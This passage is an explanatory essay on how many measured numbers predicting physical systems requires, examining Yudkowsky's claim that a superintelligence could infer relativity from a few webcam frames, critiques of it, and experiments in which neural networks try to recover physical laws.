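# How many measured numbers it takes to predict a complex system, and whether prediction without data is possible

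## What a prediction needs, and what the dispute is about

A scientific prediction is a statement about something nobody has yet observed, worked out from a model of the system. Most models contain numbers, some of which follow from mathematics or basic physical law, while others can only be measured. The proportion differs greatly between models of a planet's orbit, the strength of a steel beam and the course of an epidemic. Scientists, philosophers and, more recently, people who write about artificial intelligence have disagreed about how many of the measured numbers a very capable reasoner could calculate instead, and how much, if anything, it would need to observe.

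A prediction of this kind needs four things. The first is the form of a law, meaning an equation or rule that connects the quantities involved. The second is values for the law's parameters, the numbers that the form leaves open. Some parameters are constants, with the same value everywhere, like the charge of the electron. Others are fitted coefficients, which people choose so that a model matches measurements of a particular kind of system, like the number that sets the air resistance of a certain shape of car. The third is the starting state (also called the initial conditions), which is the condition of the system when the prediction begins. The fourth is enough computation to get from these to an answer.

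### The numbers in a pendulum

A weight on a string is enough to show all this. Suppose someone wants the period T, the time for one full swing out and back, and suspects that it depends on the length L of the string, the mass m of the weight and the acceleration g with which things fall at that place. Dimensional analysis, which relies only on the rule that both sides of an equation must have the same units, then nearly settles the form of the law. Let T be proportional to Lᵃgᵇmᶜ. The answer is in seconds, so the kilograms have to drop out and c = 0. Since g is in metres per second squared, the seconds require −2b = 1 and the metres require a + b = 0. That leaves

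T = C √(L/g)

with C a pure number. Units cannot fix C, but Newton's second law can. For small swings it gives the equation θ″ = −(g/L)θ for the angle θ, and the solutions of that equation repeat after a time 2π√(L/g). So C = 2π, about 6.28, and nobody has to time a pendulum to find it.

L and g, however, have to be measured. No theory of pendulums gives the length of this particular string. One can calculate g from Newton's gravitational constant and the mass and radius of the Earth, but that only replaces one measured number with three. With L = 1 metre and g = 9.81 metres per second squared, the period is about 2.0 seconds. Also, g is not a constant in the sense above, because it varies from about 9.78 at the equator to 9.83 at the poles. A pendulum clock carried from a pole to the equator without adjustment would lose nearly four minutes a day.

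The algebra also started from a list of quantities assumed to matter, and that assumption is a claim about the world. The method of units cannot show that the colour of the string or the phase of the Moon makes no difference.

The starting state has little effect on a pendulum's period. A pendulum that swings out to 30 degrees takes about 1.7 percent longer than the simple formula gives, and that correction can also be derived mathematically. But the weight's position at a given moment depends heavily on the starting state, and predicting it also requires more precise parameters. An error of 0.1 percent in the period is unnoticeable over one swing, but after 500 swings, or about 17 minutes, the prediction is half a cycle off and puts the weight on the wrong side. This error grows in proportion to time, whereas errors in chaotic systems such as the atmosphere grow exponentially.

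Real pendulums also slow down, because air resists them. The usual formula for the force is F = ½ρC_dAv², where ρ is the density of the air, A is the area the object presents to it, v is the speed and C_d is the drag coefficient. C_d is roughly 0.5 for a smooth sphere at moderate speeds, about 1 for a cube and below 0.1 for a well streamlined body. Engineers usually measure it in a wind tunnel, but the equations of fluid flow determine it once the shape, the speed and the properties of the air are given, much as Newton's law determines C. George Stokes calculated the drag on a very slow-moving sphere by hand in the nineteenth century. For most shapes at ordinary speeds, the same calculation needs a very large computer and costs more than a wind tunnel test.

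A measured coefficient can therefore represent either a fact that nobody could have deduced, like the length of the string, or the result of a calculation that nobody has carried out. Much of the dispute is about what proportion of coefficients are of each kind.

Computation can be the only obstacle to prediction. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) uses chess as an example. People wrote all the rules, the starting position is known, and there are no constants of nature or hidden facts to measure. A table with the true value of every position exists in principle but is far too large to build. Researchers at DeepMind trained a network of 270 million fitted numbers to imitate the judgements of a conventional chess engine. Without looking ahead during play, the network reached a rating near 2900 in fast online games, but it was still weaker than the engine. Since chess has nothing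 to measure, all 270 million numbers serve to reduce the amount of search needed. rfarell concedes that none of this rules out a compact formula for chess positions, though people have looked for one without finding it.

### The two views

One view, which can be called the few-constants view, is that a few simple laws and constants fix most outcomes, so a strong reasoner needs little data. A commenter on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong, asked what it means, in principle, to need an experiment if our best laws of physics fit on a postcard. Experiments were necessary to pin down the laws, but after that, on this account, they mainly save computation, often an enormous amount of it. Someone who holds this view can accept that medicine and engineering are full of coefficients and regard them all as wind-tunnel numbers, measured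 mainly to save computation.

The many-coefficients view holds that most systems of interest depend on many numbers that can be learned only by measurement. rfarell argues for something close to this view, using drugs as the example. A drug's effect is the long-run behaviour of a whole body with feedbacks at many scales, and even a reasoner who knew every molecular rule would often have to run a trial to learn it. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) excerpts an economic version of the argument by Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. His example is an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. He proposes to treat intelligence the same way, by speaking of its "marginal returns" and asking which other factors become the limit when intelligence is very high. He expects intelligence to provide ways around many of these limits over time.

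The postcard argument is strong on laws and constants but weak on the starting state. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the laws describe how things develop from a given beginning, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would still have to find out what a dog is before it could say anything useful about one. Dogs are the outcome of a long history with many accidents, which no equation on the postcard records. The commenter with the postcard partly conceded the point, agreeing that simulating lumps of atoms weighing 50 to 100 kilograms would hardly be a practical way to solve biology, and that there is surely still data to collect. But the commenter maintained that how much data human researchers require is a poor guide to how much is necessary.

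This position is easier to defend than the slogan about the postcard, but harder to test. It changes the question from whether prediction without data is possible to how much data is needed, and the answer can be different for a crystal and a stock market.

### A few minutes of video

An older forum exchange was about the amount of data needed from the start. One writer, the optimist, rejected the idea that understanding the world takes many experiments. The optimist argued that almost any video a few minutes long would have been enough to derive Newtonian physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too, and that the historical experiments served to create agreement among scientists. The optimist was also willing to bet that AI models would derive something like relativity from video alone within fifteen years.

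The doubter in the exchange replied that a very large number of incorrect physical models would fit the same few minutes. Machine-learning models trained on too little data routinely learn a pattern that matches the examples and fails elsewhere. The doubter compared this to watching someone read out numbers from a deck of cards. A viewer who has never heard of cards and sees only a few draws can't tell that there are 52 cards, and simpler explanations will fit. Noise in the picture makes the correct model even harder to identify.

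The optimist granted that other models fit the video. A list of its pixels, for example, reproduces every frame perfectly. The question was whether any other model is nearly as simple. The optimist estimated that a simulation of relativity with no limit on computing time would take perhaps 500 lines of Python and under 10,000 bits, whereas a neural network that fits the same frames usually has at least a megabyte of parameters.

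That argument relies heavily on simplicity, which has an exact meaning. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data in question. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. Solomonoff induction, the subject of *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, uses description length to set the prior. It considers every possible program, gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, discards the programs whose output contradicts the data, and predicts with those that remain. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less probable. The two become equally probable only if the data are 1,024 times more probable under the longer hypothesis. The optimist explicitly offered this procedure as an ideal. No computer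 can carry it out in full, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

By this standard, the pixel list is much worse than a short law. An uncompressed three-minute video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second holds about 40 billion bits, and a law of a few thousand bits that accounts for even a small part of them saves far more bits than it takes to state. So the doubter's remark that wrong models always exist does not settle the matter, because most of them are far too long.

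Preferring short programs does not always help to choose between rival descriptions, because some are equally short. Suppose the video shows a pendulum and nothing else of known size. The period depends on L and g only through their ratio, so a string of 1 metre on Earth and one of about 16.5 centimetres on the Moon give the same period. The two descriptions are equally short, and a viewer can have exactly the right law and still be wrong about both parameters. A program can also predict motion well without finding the textbook variables. Columbia Engineering describes one that analysed the movement of a device with moving arms and predicted it well from four variables the program had identified. Two of them corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. Boyuan Chen, who led the work, and his colleagues compared the other two with velocities, energies and every combination they could think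 of, but nothing quite matched.

The program that reproduces a video also needs more than a law. It must include the objects, their starting positions, and the rules that turn light from the scene into pixels. In a related discussion, one participant guessed that these connecting rules would take a megabyte, about 800 times the optimist's figure for relativity. The guess may be far off, but if it is even roughly right, the law is a small part of the description, and most of what a viewer has to learn from the film is about the particular room and camera.

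Data help a prediction only to the extent that they are relevant to the question, and not all of the 40 billion bits are about physics. The blogger titotal, arguing against the related claim that a superintelligence could infer general relativity from film of a falling apple, points out that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more information than a toy camera would in the same darkness. Neighbouring frames of a film also mostly repeat each other.

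### What reasoning can and cannot add

Information theory has a measure for that. Let X be the fact in question and D the data. The mutual information I(X; D) is the average number of bits by which knowledge of D reduces uncertainty about X. Let f(D) be the result of any analysis of the data, however clever, that has no other access to X. The data-processing inequality then states:

I(X; f(D)) ≤ I(X; D)

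Anyone who has D can compute f(D), so someone who has only f(D) cannot have more information about X than someone who has D. Reasoning can therefore extract the information D contains about X, but cannot add to it.

Let D be the angle of a pendulum in a vacuum at each instant, and let X be the mass of its weight. Mass dropped out of the formula, so I(X; D) is zero, and no reasoner can improve its guess about the mass, however able it is or however long it studies the angles. In air, the mass affects the angles, because a heavy weight keeps swinging longer than a light one of the same size and shape. But the motion depends on the drag coefficient and the mass only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the angles unchanged.

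The inequality is compatible with the calculation of C = 2π, because it applies to uncertainty about the world and assumes a reasoner who already sees every mathematical consequence of what they know. Real reasoners don't, so they can still learn a lot by thinking. The inequality also doesn't show how close human science comes to the ceiling. A participant on the few-constants side of the older exchange argued that further experiments become necessary only when a reasoner is already making the best possible use of what it has observed, and called that a "monstrously high bar". This seems right for facts that left a trace in existing records, which may well support many conclusions that nobody has drawn. But other facts can't be recovered this way. As rfarell puts it, a superintelligence "cannot recover bits the world no longer contains", and the same holds for bits that nobody ever collected.

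### Without data and without new data

A person who sees an ordinary colour film of the same pendulum may estimate the mass much more accurately. The ball is dull grey and looks like lead, so the viewer uses its apparent size to estimate a mass of two kilograms. This does not break the inequality, because the colour helps only someone who knows the density of lead, and people know that from earlier measurements. If E stands for such earlier observations, the upper bound is I(X; D, E), which can be far higher than I(X; D). The viewer had a good prior, which came partly from old measurements.

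Predicting without data is therefore different from predicting without new data. The first means using no observations of the world, and the second means using existing records but making no fresh measurements. An engineer who looks up the drag coefficient of a sphere and calculates how soon a pendulum will come to rest makes no new measurements, but relies on ones other people made in wind tunnels. Any AI system that learned from human records also relies on earlier measurements. Its training text contains the value of g, tables of drag coefficients, the pendulum formula, and many less obvious hints about which quantities usually matter. If it correctly predicts the behaviour of a new device at the first attempt, it may make many experiments unnecessary, but the prediction still depends on existing data.

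The participants in the older exchange ran into this distinction when they argued about a Russian peasant in 1900 with a superhuman mind. The doubter thought the peasant might plough slightly better, and might need decades of harvests to improve on what the village elders already taught. The optimist expected the peasant to make artificial fertiliser from household goods and then grow rich. The optimist wrote that the peasant lacks only the theory and other people's observations that modern scientists have, and that such a mind could produce these for itself. It could perhaps produce the theory, but it can get the observations only by making them or reading about them. A peasant who sets out to discover chemistry with kitchen vessels is collecting new data, however few trials it takes.

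A reasoner with no data at all would lack even the peasant's experience of fields and weather. It could still rank hypotheses by description length, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language can shift the comparison between two hypotheses by a thousand bits, which changes their relative weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Billions of bits of relevant data would soon outweigh that shift, but without data nothing can correct it. A human designer would probably choose a language in which familiar physics is short to write, and so would pass on some of what people have learned from observation. The reasoner could also do mathematics. It could prove that anything obeying θ″ = −(g/L)θ repeats after 2π√(L/g), but it would have no reason to think that anything obeys this equation.

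## Gravity from three frames of video

The best-known claim about how little a strong reasoner would have to observe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he imagined a superintelligence that watches the world through a webcam and adjusts the probabilities of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule. He wrote that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, as a hypothesis. Relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", because Newton's mechanics might rank higher, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He added that the superintelligence might guess the theory from one frame if it showed a bent blade of grass.

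The idea of learning from single frames comes from the short story that takes up most of the essay, in which humans stand for an AI and the senders of a message stand for us. Stars begin to flicker at about one bit per second, and a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 spends decades studying the message. The first 4,194,304 bits seem to form a picture. After years of work two theories remain, one that the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, the other that it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule). To test the theories, bright students who have seen only the first 32 rows try to predict the other 224. A second picture fits only the five-dimensional theory. The third shows accelerations and requires a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

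Yudkowsky decided what the pictures in his story contained, so the story isn't evidence that real pictures contain this much, but it does make the reasoning clear. Two frames of a moving object give its speed and three give its acceleration, which a theory of gravity has to explain.

### What the motion shows

Suppose the apple falls with constant acceleration a. The distance it has fallen by time t, measured from some mark, is

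x(t) = x₀ + v₀t + ½at²

The three unknowns in this formula are the position x₀ and speed v₀ at the first frame, and the acceleration. Three frames give three positions, and exactly one curve of this form passes through them. The formula therefore fits the first three frames perfectly however the object moves, even if it is a bird. The fourth frame is the first test, because the formula predicts the position there from the other three: x₄ = 3x₃ − 3x₂ + x₁.

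The second difference of the positions in three frames, x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, equals the acceleration times the square of the interval between frames. At 30 frames a second that is g/900, or about 1.1 centimetres. If each pixel covers 1 millimetre and the only error comes from rounding to the nearest pixel, a position is typically off by 0.29 millimetres. The three errors combine to about 0.7 millimetres in the second difference, which is an error of about 6 percent in g. The test in the fourth frame is also weak, since it could easily miss an acceleration that changed by a third during the tenth of a second the four frames span. With all 14 or so frames of a one-metre fall, the error in g shrinks to about 0.1 percent.

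Even this assumes that the viewer knows the scale. The film gives an acceleration of about 11 pixels per frame per frame, and converting that to metres per second squared requires knowing the size of something in the picture and the time between frames.

These measurements are not precise enough to show how gravity depends on distance. Under Newton's law, masses m and M a distance r apart attract each other with a force F = GmM/r², so g grows as the apple gets closer to the centre of the Earth. Over a one-metre fall it grows by about 3 parts in 10 million, which shifts the apple by about 50 nanometres, or 1/20,000 of a pixel's width. Air resistance holds a 100-gram apple back by about 3 millimetres over the same distance, roughly 60,000 times that shift. The effect of relativity is even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, it changes the value of g that Newton's law gives for a planet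 of known mass and radius by less than one part in a billion. A viewer who measures g from the film could not detect even that, because the measured value already includes the correction.

### Apples that do not attract each other

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a long reply to Yudkowsky. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravitation a high probability after three frames, and relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky did not explicitly claim that much, and titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible. But titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the right equations, and says what matters is whether the reasoner has learned something usable from the frames.

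Two apples falling side by side speed up at the same rate in the same direction and do not visibly move towards each other. titotal argues that, for a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the mass, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and a closed case to keep out the wind, and titotal points out that nobody performs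 such an experiment by accident.

Many other theories fit the film. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the force might depend on a hidden property like electric charge, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Even if masses do attract, the force could fall off as 1/r³ instead of 1/r², because the film shows no change in the force with distance. Some readers objected that the inverse square is the natural guess in three dimensions, since an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows as r². That is a good reason to try the inverse square early, but the film can't test it.

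Another of titotal's alternatives is a camera on a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate. This example helps Yudkowsky more than titotal acknowledges, because general relativity grew out of Einstein's observation that a person in a small closed cabin cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. A reasoner that took the possibility of a spaceship seriously would have the theory's founding idea, but no evidence for the rest of it. The observations that did most to establish relativity were astronomical. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives the older figure of 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

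The blade of grass is no more informative about gravity. The shape of a thin blade that sags under its own weight depends on one number, wL³/B, where w is its weight per unit of length, L its length and B its resistance to bending. A stiff blade in strong gravity can look exactly like a floppy one in weak gravity. Telling them apart requires knowing the density and stiffness of grass, and titotal notes that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that no webcam can capture.

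### The case from short programs

Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. He writes that an additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity uncorrelated with it. He argues that these limits are far above anything people achieve, and he uses Solomonoff induction as the measure of what is possible.

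In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2009) gives a simple argument for assigning a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, as this method does. He considers programs of up to L bits, where L is very large. A program that needs only n bits and ignores the rest appears about 2^(L−n) times among the programs of length L, once for each way to fill the unused bits. A program picked at random is therefore a version of it with a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. By the same counting, if the shortest program for the data so far has l bits, and the shortest one that also produces a particular continuation has l′ bits, that continuation has a probability of about 2^−(l′−l). If our universe is the output of a program picked in this way, the argument proves that simple theories predict best. Nobody can check that assumption, although Hutter thinks that assuming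 some structure in the world is as safe as trusting logic.

Laws of physics do well by this standard because they are short. Hutter estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and that the shortest version might need only a tenth of that. A single uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about 7.4 million bits, and three frames hold 22 million, which is over a hundred times the larger estimate. On these figures, the webcam supplies far more data than it takes to single out the laws.

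Measuring simplicity by description length also weakens one of titotal's objections. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, a viewer has to suppose that an off-screen object is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. titotal thinks that Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two equally good theories, counts heavily against this. But a program's length depends on how many digits it specifies, and a huge round number needs few. Hutter estimates that picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes only about 75 bits. An unseen planet would also add few bits to the program, though they are unnecessary here because a single number for the acceleration reproduces the film just as well.

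Hardly any of the 22 million bits are about the fall. Picking out one of 480 rows takes about 9 bits, so the apple's heights in three frames come to about 27 bits, or somewhat more if the viewer can locate its edges to a fraction of a pixel. A theory that predicts 27 bits perfectly improves its odds against pure chance by a factor of at most 2²⁷, about 134 million. This offsets only 27 bits of extra length in the theory, which is too little to justify a law thousands of bits long. If three frames are to lead to relativity, the evidence has to come from the rest of the picture.

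### What else is in the picture

A frame of an apple outdoors also contains shadows, reflections, perhaps drops of water, and lens distortions. Commenters on *That Alien Message* listed what a film of a falling rock might show. The shape of the fall could reveal the density of the air, the rock's appearance could hint at the planet's chemistry, and the three colour channels suggest that the camera's makers see three colours. Another commenter replied that the resolution is probably too low to measure air resistance, and that a mind that does not yet know basic physics may be unable to calculate the properties of minerals from first principles.

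One of the commenters sketched a longer chain of inference. A blue sky relates the wavelength of light to the size of gas molecules. The inverse-square force between charges, combined with the symmetry of special relativity, yields the laws of electricity and magnetism. These laws cannot explain why atoms are stable, which points towards quantum mechanics. Relativity would then be inferred from light, with little use of the apple's motion. Most of these steps are sound physics, but the commenter already knew where they lead. A mind without that knowledge would also have to explore the many chains that lead nowhere. The same commenter thought the hardest questions to answer from the film would be what the objects are made of and what values the fundamental constants have. This is a serious concession for the few-constants view, because the constants are the part of physics that mathematics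 does not supply.

The camera discards much of the information such a chain needs. Light reaches it as a continuous spectrum, but the file stores only three numbers per pixel. Many different spectra therefore produce identical pixels, and no analysis can tell them apart. titotal adds that even the full spectrum of a glowing body would be of little use until the viewer had worked out what temperature is.

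titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The apple and the grass that illustrate the post are computer graphics, and the software that drew them contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A picture can evidently look right without the physics. Defenders of the claim answered that real photographs contain traces that rendered ones lack, and that even a rendered apple exists only because a universe with real physics produced somebody to draw it. The latter argument is hard to dismiss in principle. It does require the reasoner to work out which laws of physics permit living things that make cameras, a far larger calculation than anything to do with an apple.

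### The rules that link laws to pixels

The n in the weight 2⁻ⁿ is the length of the whole program, including the rules that turn the scene into pixels. In his criterion, Hutter likewise splits a theory into a program q that generates the universe and a program s that extracts the observations of one observer, which can be a video camera. He selects the pair with the smallest total length.

He shows why both parts have to count with a deliberately absurd theory of everything, the string made by writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). A very short program can generate this string, which contains every finite sequence of bits, including any film anyone could make. The theory is useless because specifying where our own observations begin in the string takes as many bits as writing them out.

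The choice between Sun-centred and Earth-centred models of the planets is a milder, historical example of the trade-off. The Sun-centred model is simpler, but astronomers observe from the Earth, so its program s also needs a change of coordinates that the Earth-centred model doesn't need. If both models were perfectly accurate, the Sun-centred one would be preferred only if it saved more bits in q than it added in s.

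This suggests that a predictor given only three frames of the apple might settle on bad physics. One participant in the discussion of titotal's post expected this of AIXI, an idealised agent designed by Hutter that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The participant thought that, given frames of a falling apple, AIXI would favour laws more complicated than Newton's that came with simpler linking rules. A world that consists of a flat picture with a red patch sliding down it, for example, needs no lens, light or planet. If the linking rules for a real camera take a megabyte (an earlier participant's guess), they use 8 million bits, more than an entire frame, and the physical theory has to save that many bits by compressing the picture better than the flat world does. With three frames it may well fail. An hour of varied film would probably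 reverse the result, since the linking rules only have to be specified once and a real scene keeps producing shadows and turning objects that the flat world must describe one by one.

### Whether relativity is simple

The linking rules matter much less in a comparison between Newton and Einstein, because the apple, camera and lens are the same for both theories. Hutter treats an approximate theory as a program plus a table of the bits it gets wrong. For planets, Newton's table is longer than Einstein's. For the apple, a position to the nearest millimetre in a metre takes 10 binary digits, and a relativistic correction of one part in a billion would first appear around the thirtieth. The two tables are therefore the same, and the film does not change the odds between the theories. If relativity takes k more bits to state than Newton's law, its odds relative to Newton's law are 2⁻ᵏ, however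 many frames the camera records.

Whether relativity could be a serious hypothesis then depends on k. titotal holds that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, is much easier to compute and does not require space and time to curve. Others point out that Einstein's field equations fit on one line in the notation of curved geometry, which Bernhard Riemann had developed decades before Einstein needed it. They argue that to a mind that knew this geometry as well as we know flat space, the flat version might seem like the special case that needs explaining. They also object to counting ease of computation, because Solomonoff's weights depend on how long a program is, not how fast it runs.

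This last objection is correct, but the one-line equation is still the wrong thing to measure. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs that produce data, so their length has to include a method of solving the equations, however slow, and definitions of all the symbols. Hutter estimates that the laws take one line, or about a page with their constants, while the working program takes ten pages. Turning the equations into a program probably adds more length for relativity than for Newton's law, because relativity's equations are much harder to solve.

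For someone who already knew, as Einstein did, that light has the same speed for every observer, relativity was arguably the simpler way to fit gravity in with the rest of physics. Three frames of an apple do not establish this. Without it, which theory is simpler depends partly on the programming language used to write them, and the film cannot correct for that choice because it fits both theories equally well. If relativity's program is 10 bits longer than Newton's, relativity starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and a careful reasoner would keep it in mind. If it is 1,000 bits longer, the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

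Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, which protects the claim from most of titotal's arguments but also makes the apple less important. A reasoner that follows Solomonoff's procedure considers every program, including relativity, before it has seen any frames. The film can make gravity worth thinking about, but it can't supply G, c or the mass of the Earth. To make a prediction about Mercury, the reasoner would need those numbers, or measurements that stand in for them, and a reason to choose between relativity and Newtonian gravity.

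### The cost of finding the answer

So far the reasoner has had unlimited computing power, which no real one has. Hutter quotes Ray Solomonoff, who invented the method, as saying that although nobody can compute it, it can serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems". *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, is about the gap between that standard and what a physical machine could do. Even if three images determine the theory of gravity, the writer doubts that any superintelligence would find it.

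The essay compares getting from pixels to gravity with finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains everything needed for the answer, but 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and the writer says that the work for a couple of hundred would not fit into the lifespan of the universe. That is true of trying every route, but by 2006 mathematicians had found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and proved that it was the shortest, using methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes at once. The example therefore supports both sides, because an answer can take too much computation to find even when the data determine it, and a better method can sometimes make it possible to find. As the writer admits, nobody knows how many steps it takes to get from pixels to gravity.

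The writer's other argument is that a superintelligence without any knowledge is a contradiction in terms. Every learning system favours some hypotheses over others before it sees data, which engineers call its inductive bias. Some image networks, for instance, are built on the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves a few pixels to the left. The writer imagines somebody setting a new network's parameters at random and happening to hit the exact values of a trained one. The new network would contain all the trained network's knowledge without having learned any of it, so a good enough inductive bias is a form of knowledge. In practice, that knowledge has to come from a designer or from earlier data.

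A webcam AI that recognised an apple, guessed its size and remembered Riemann's geometry could do a great deal with three frames, but it would be relying on knowledge gained from earlier data. The preference for short programs is also a bias, though a far more general one than a memory of apples. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives a reason to expect that a reasoner with only this preference would need a very long search, a lot of data or both, though it does not show that such a general bias could never be enough.

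One of the first commenters on Yudkowsky's essay proposed giving a small, computable version of AIXI a picture of bent grass or three frames of a ball to see whether it could derive relativity. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI could do this, people would either have already solved the problem of making it safe or be doomed. The commenter replied that a demonstration required only a limited form of Solomonoff induction, not a full AI. Neural networks trained on the motion of simple objects have since made it possible to test more modest versions of the claim.

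## What trained AI systems have recovered of physical law

Programs have searched data for physical laws since the 1970s. The usual method is symbolic regression, which tries formulas built from given variables and operations (such as addition, multiplication and square roots) and keeps the short ones that fit a table of numbers. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, physicists at MIT, published a symbolic regression program called AI Feynman. It recovered all 100 formulas they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, including Newton's law of gravitation.

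The data made the program's task much easier. Udrescu and Tegmark generated the numbers from the formulas the program was meant to recover, so the tables were clean. Every column held a variable that belonged in the answer and came with its units, which let the program begin with dimensional analysis, as in the pendulum example. The program only had to find the right combination of variables, whereas an astronomer first has to decide which quantities belong in the table.

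### Finding the variables in a film

Udrescu and Tegmark (2021) addressed that decision in *Symbolic Pregression*. They imagine a camera that photographs the night sky, and ask how a program could learn that the positions of the planets are useful for prediction while the colour of Mars is not. For their test, they used a simpler case, synthetic films of a rocket moving in front of a fixed background. The rocket moved either with no force on it or under gravity, a magnetic field or one of two spring-like forces. For each type of motion, they generated 100 to 150 short flights, which gave 3,000 to 5,000 images.

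One network compressed each image to a few numbers, another rebuilt the image from those numbers, and a third predicted the next set of numbers from the previous two. Symbolic regression then searched for equations that fit the numbers and found ones of the right form for all five motions. The method also worked on images warped as if by a bad lens.

The program recovered the coefficients only up to the choice of units. For one of the spring-like forces, the simulation used ẍ = −4x and ÿ = −y, where two dots mean acceleration, and the program found ẍ = −(4/9)x and ÿ = −(1/9)y. The 4 to 1 ratio is correct, but both coefficients are a ninth of the originals, apparently because the program measures time in frames and each frame lasted a third of the simulation's time unit.

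Without guidance, the networks learned needlessly complicated coordinates. Any reversible distortion of the coordinates allows equally good predictions, because a network can undo the distortion before it predicts and restore it afterwards. There are also far more distorted coordinate systems than simple ones. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore penalised the networks for predictions that depended nonlinearly on earlier positions. They also assumed that two previous frames are enough for prediction and that only one object moves. None of these choices gives the networks a law of motion, although the preference for linear equations comes close for the four motions whose equations are linear.

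The experiment used at least a thousand times as many frames as the three in Yudkowsky's claim. That is more than the minimum required, since neural networks usually need far more examples than a problem has unknowns.

### A network that predicts orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network not designed to look for physical laws. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which learns to predict the next item in a sequence. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. These sequences contained 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer processes, with each token representing one coordinate.

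The network predicted orbits very well. Its R² was above 0.9999 on test data not used in training. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When predicting one step ahead, the network had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than guessing that the planet stays where it is.

Kepler could also predict orbits well, using ellipses and no law of force. To test whether the transformer had gone further, Vafa and colleagues devised what they call an inductive bias probe. It examines how a learner fills the gaps between a few examples, which reveals what the learner assumes.

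They first described the state of an orbit as Newton's mechanics does, by the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then made 100 small data sets, each pairing 100 orbits with numbers computed from the state by a randomly chosen linear formula. They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each set and had all 100 copies predict the numbers for the same new orbits.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues compared those orbits in pairs. If the transformer works with states, every copy, whatever the formula, should give nearly the same number to two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different numbers to two orbits in very different states. As a benchmark, they put an "oracle", a simple model that received the true states as input, through the same procedure. The transformer did badly compared with the oracle, often giving similar numbers to orbits in very different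 states and different numbers to orbits in similar states.

In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further to predict the force between planet and sun, then used symbolic regression to find the formula its predictions followed. The regression found a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's inverse-square law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

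A planet's own mass has hardly any effect on its orbit, so no learner could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the transformer two force values from every test orbit, which is enough to determine the product of the masses and leaves only the effect of distance to work out. For comparison, they used an oracle that looked up the two most similar states among the training examples. The regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times, so the examples were sufficient for a learner that had the right variables.

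The same study also included a small test of three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text contains Newton's law many times. For each of five simulated solar systems, a model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of the force predictions for the other moments were poor. Within one such system, the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from its star, so ten values are more than enough to fit that formula once someone thinks to try it. Newer models may well do better.

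### Three assumptions that change the result

The transformer's training did little to favor learning a law of force. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Kepler's description fits such data as accurately as Newton's and is about as short. Newton's has a clear advantage only when the data also include tides, falling apples, or planets that disturb each other's orbits.

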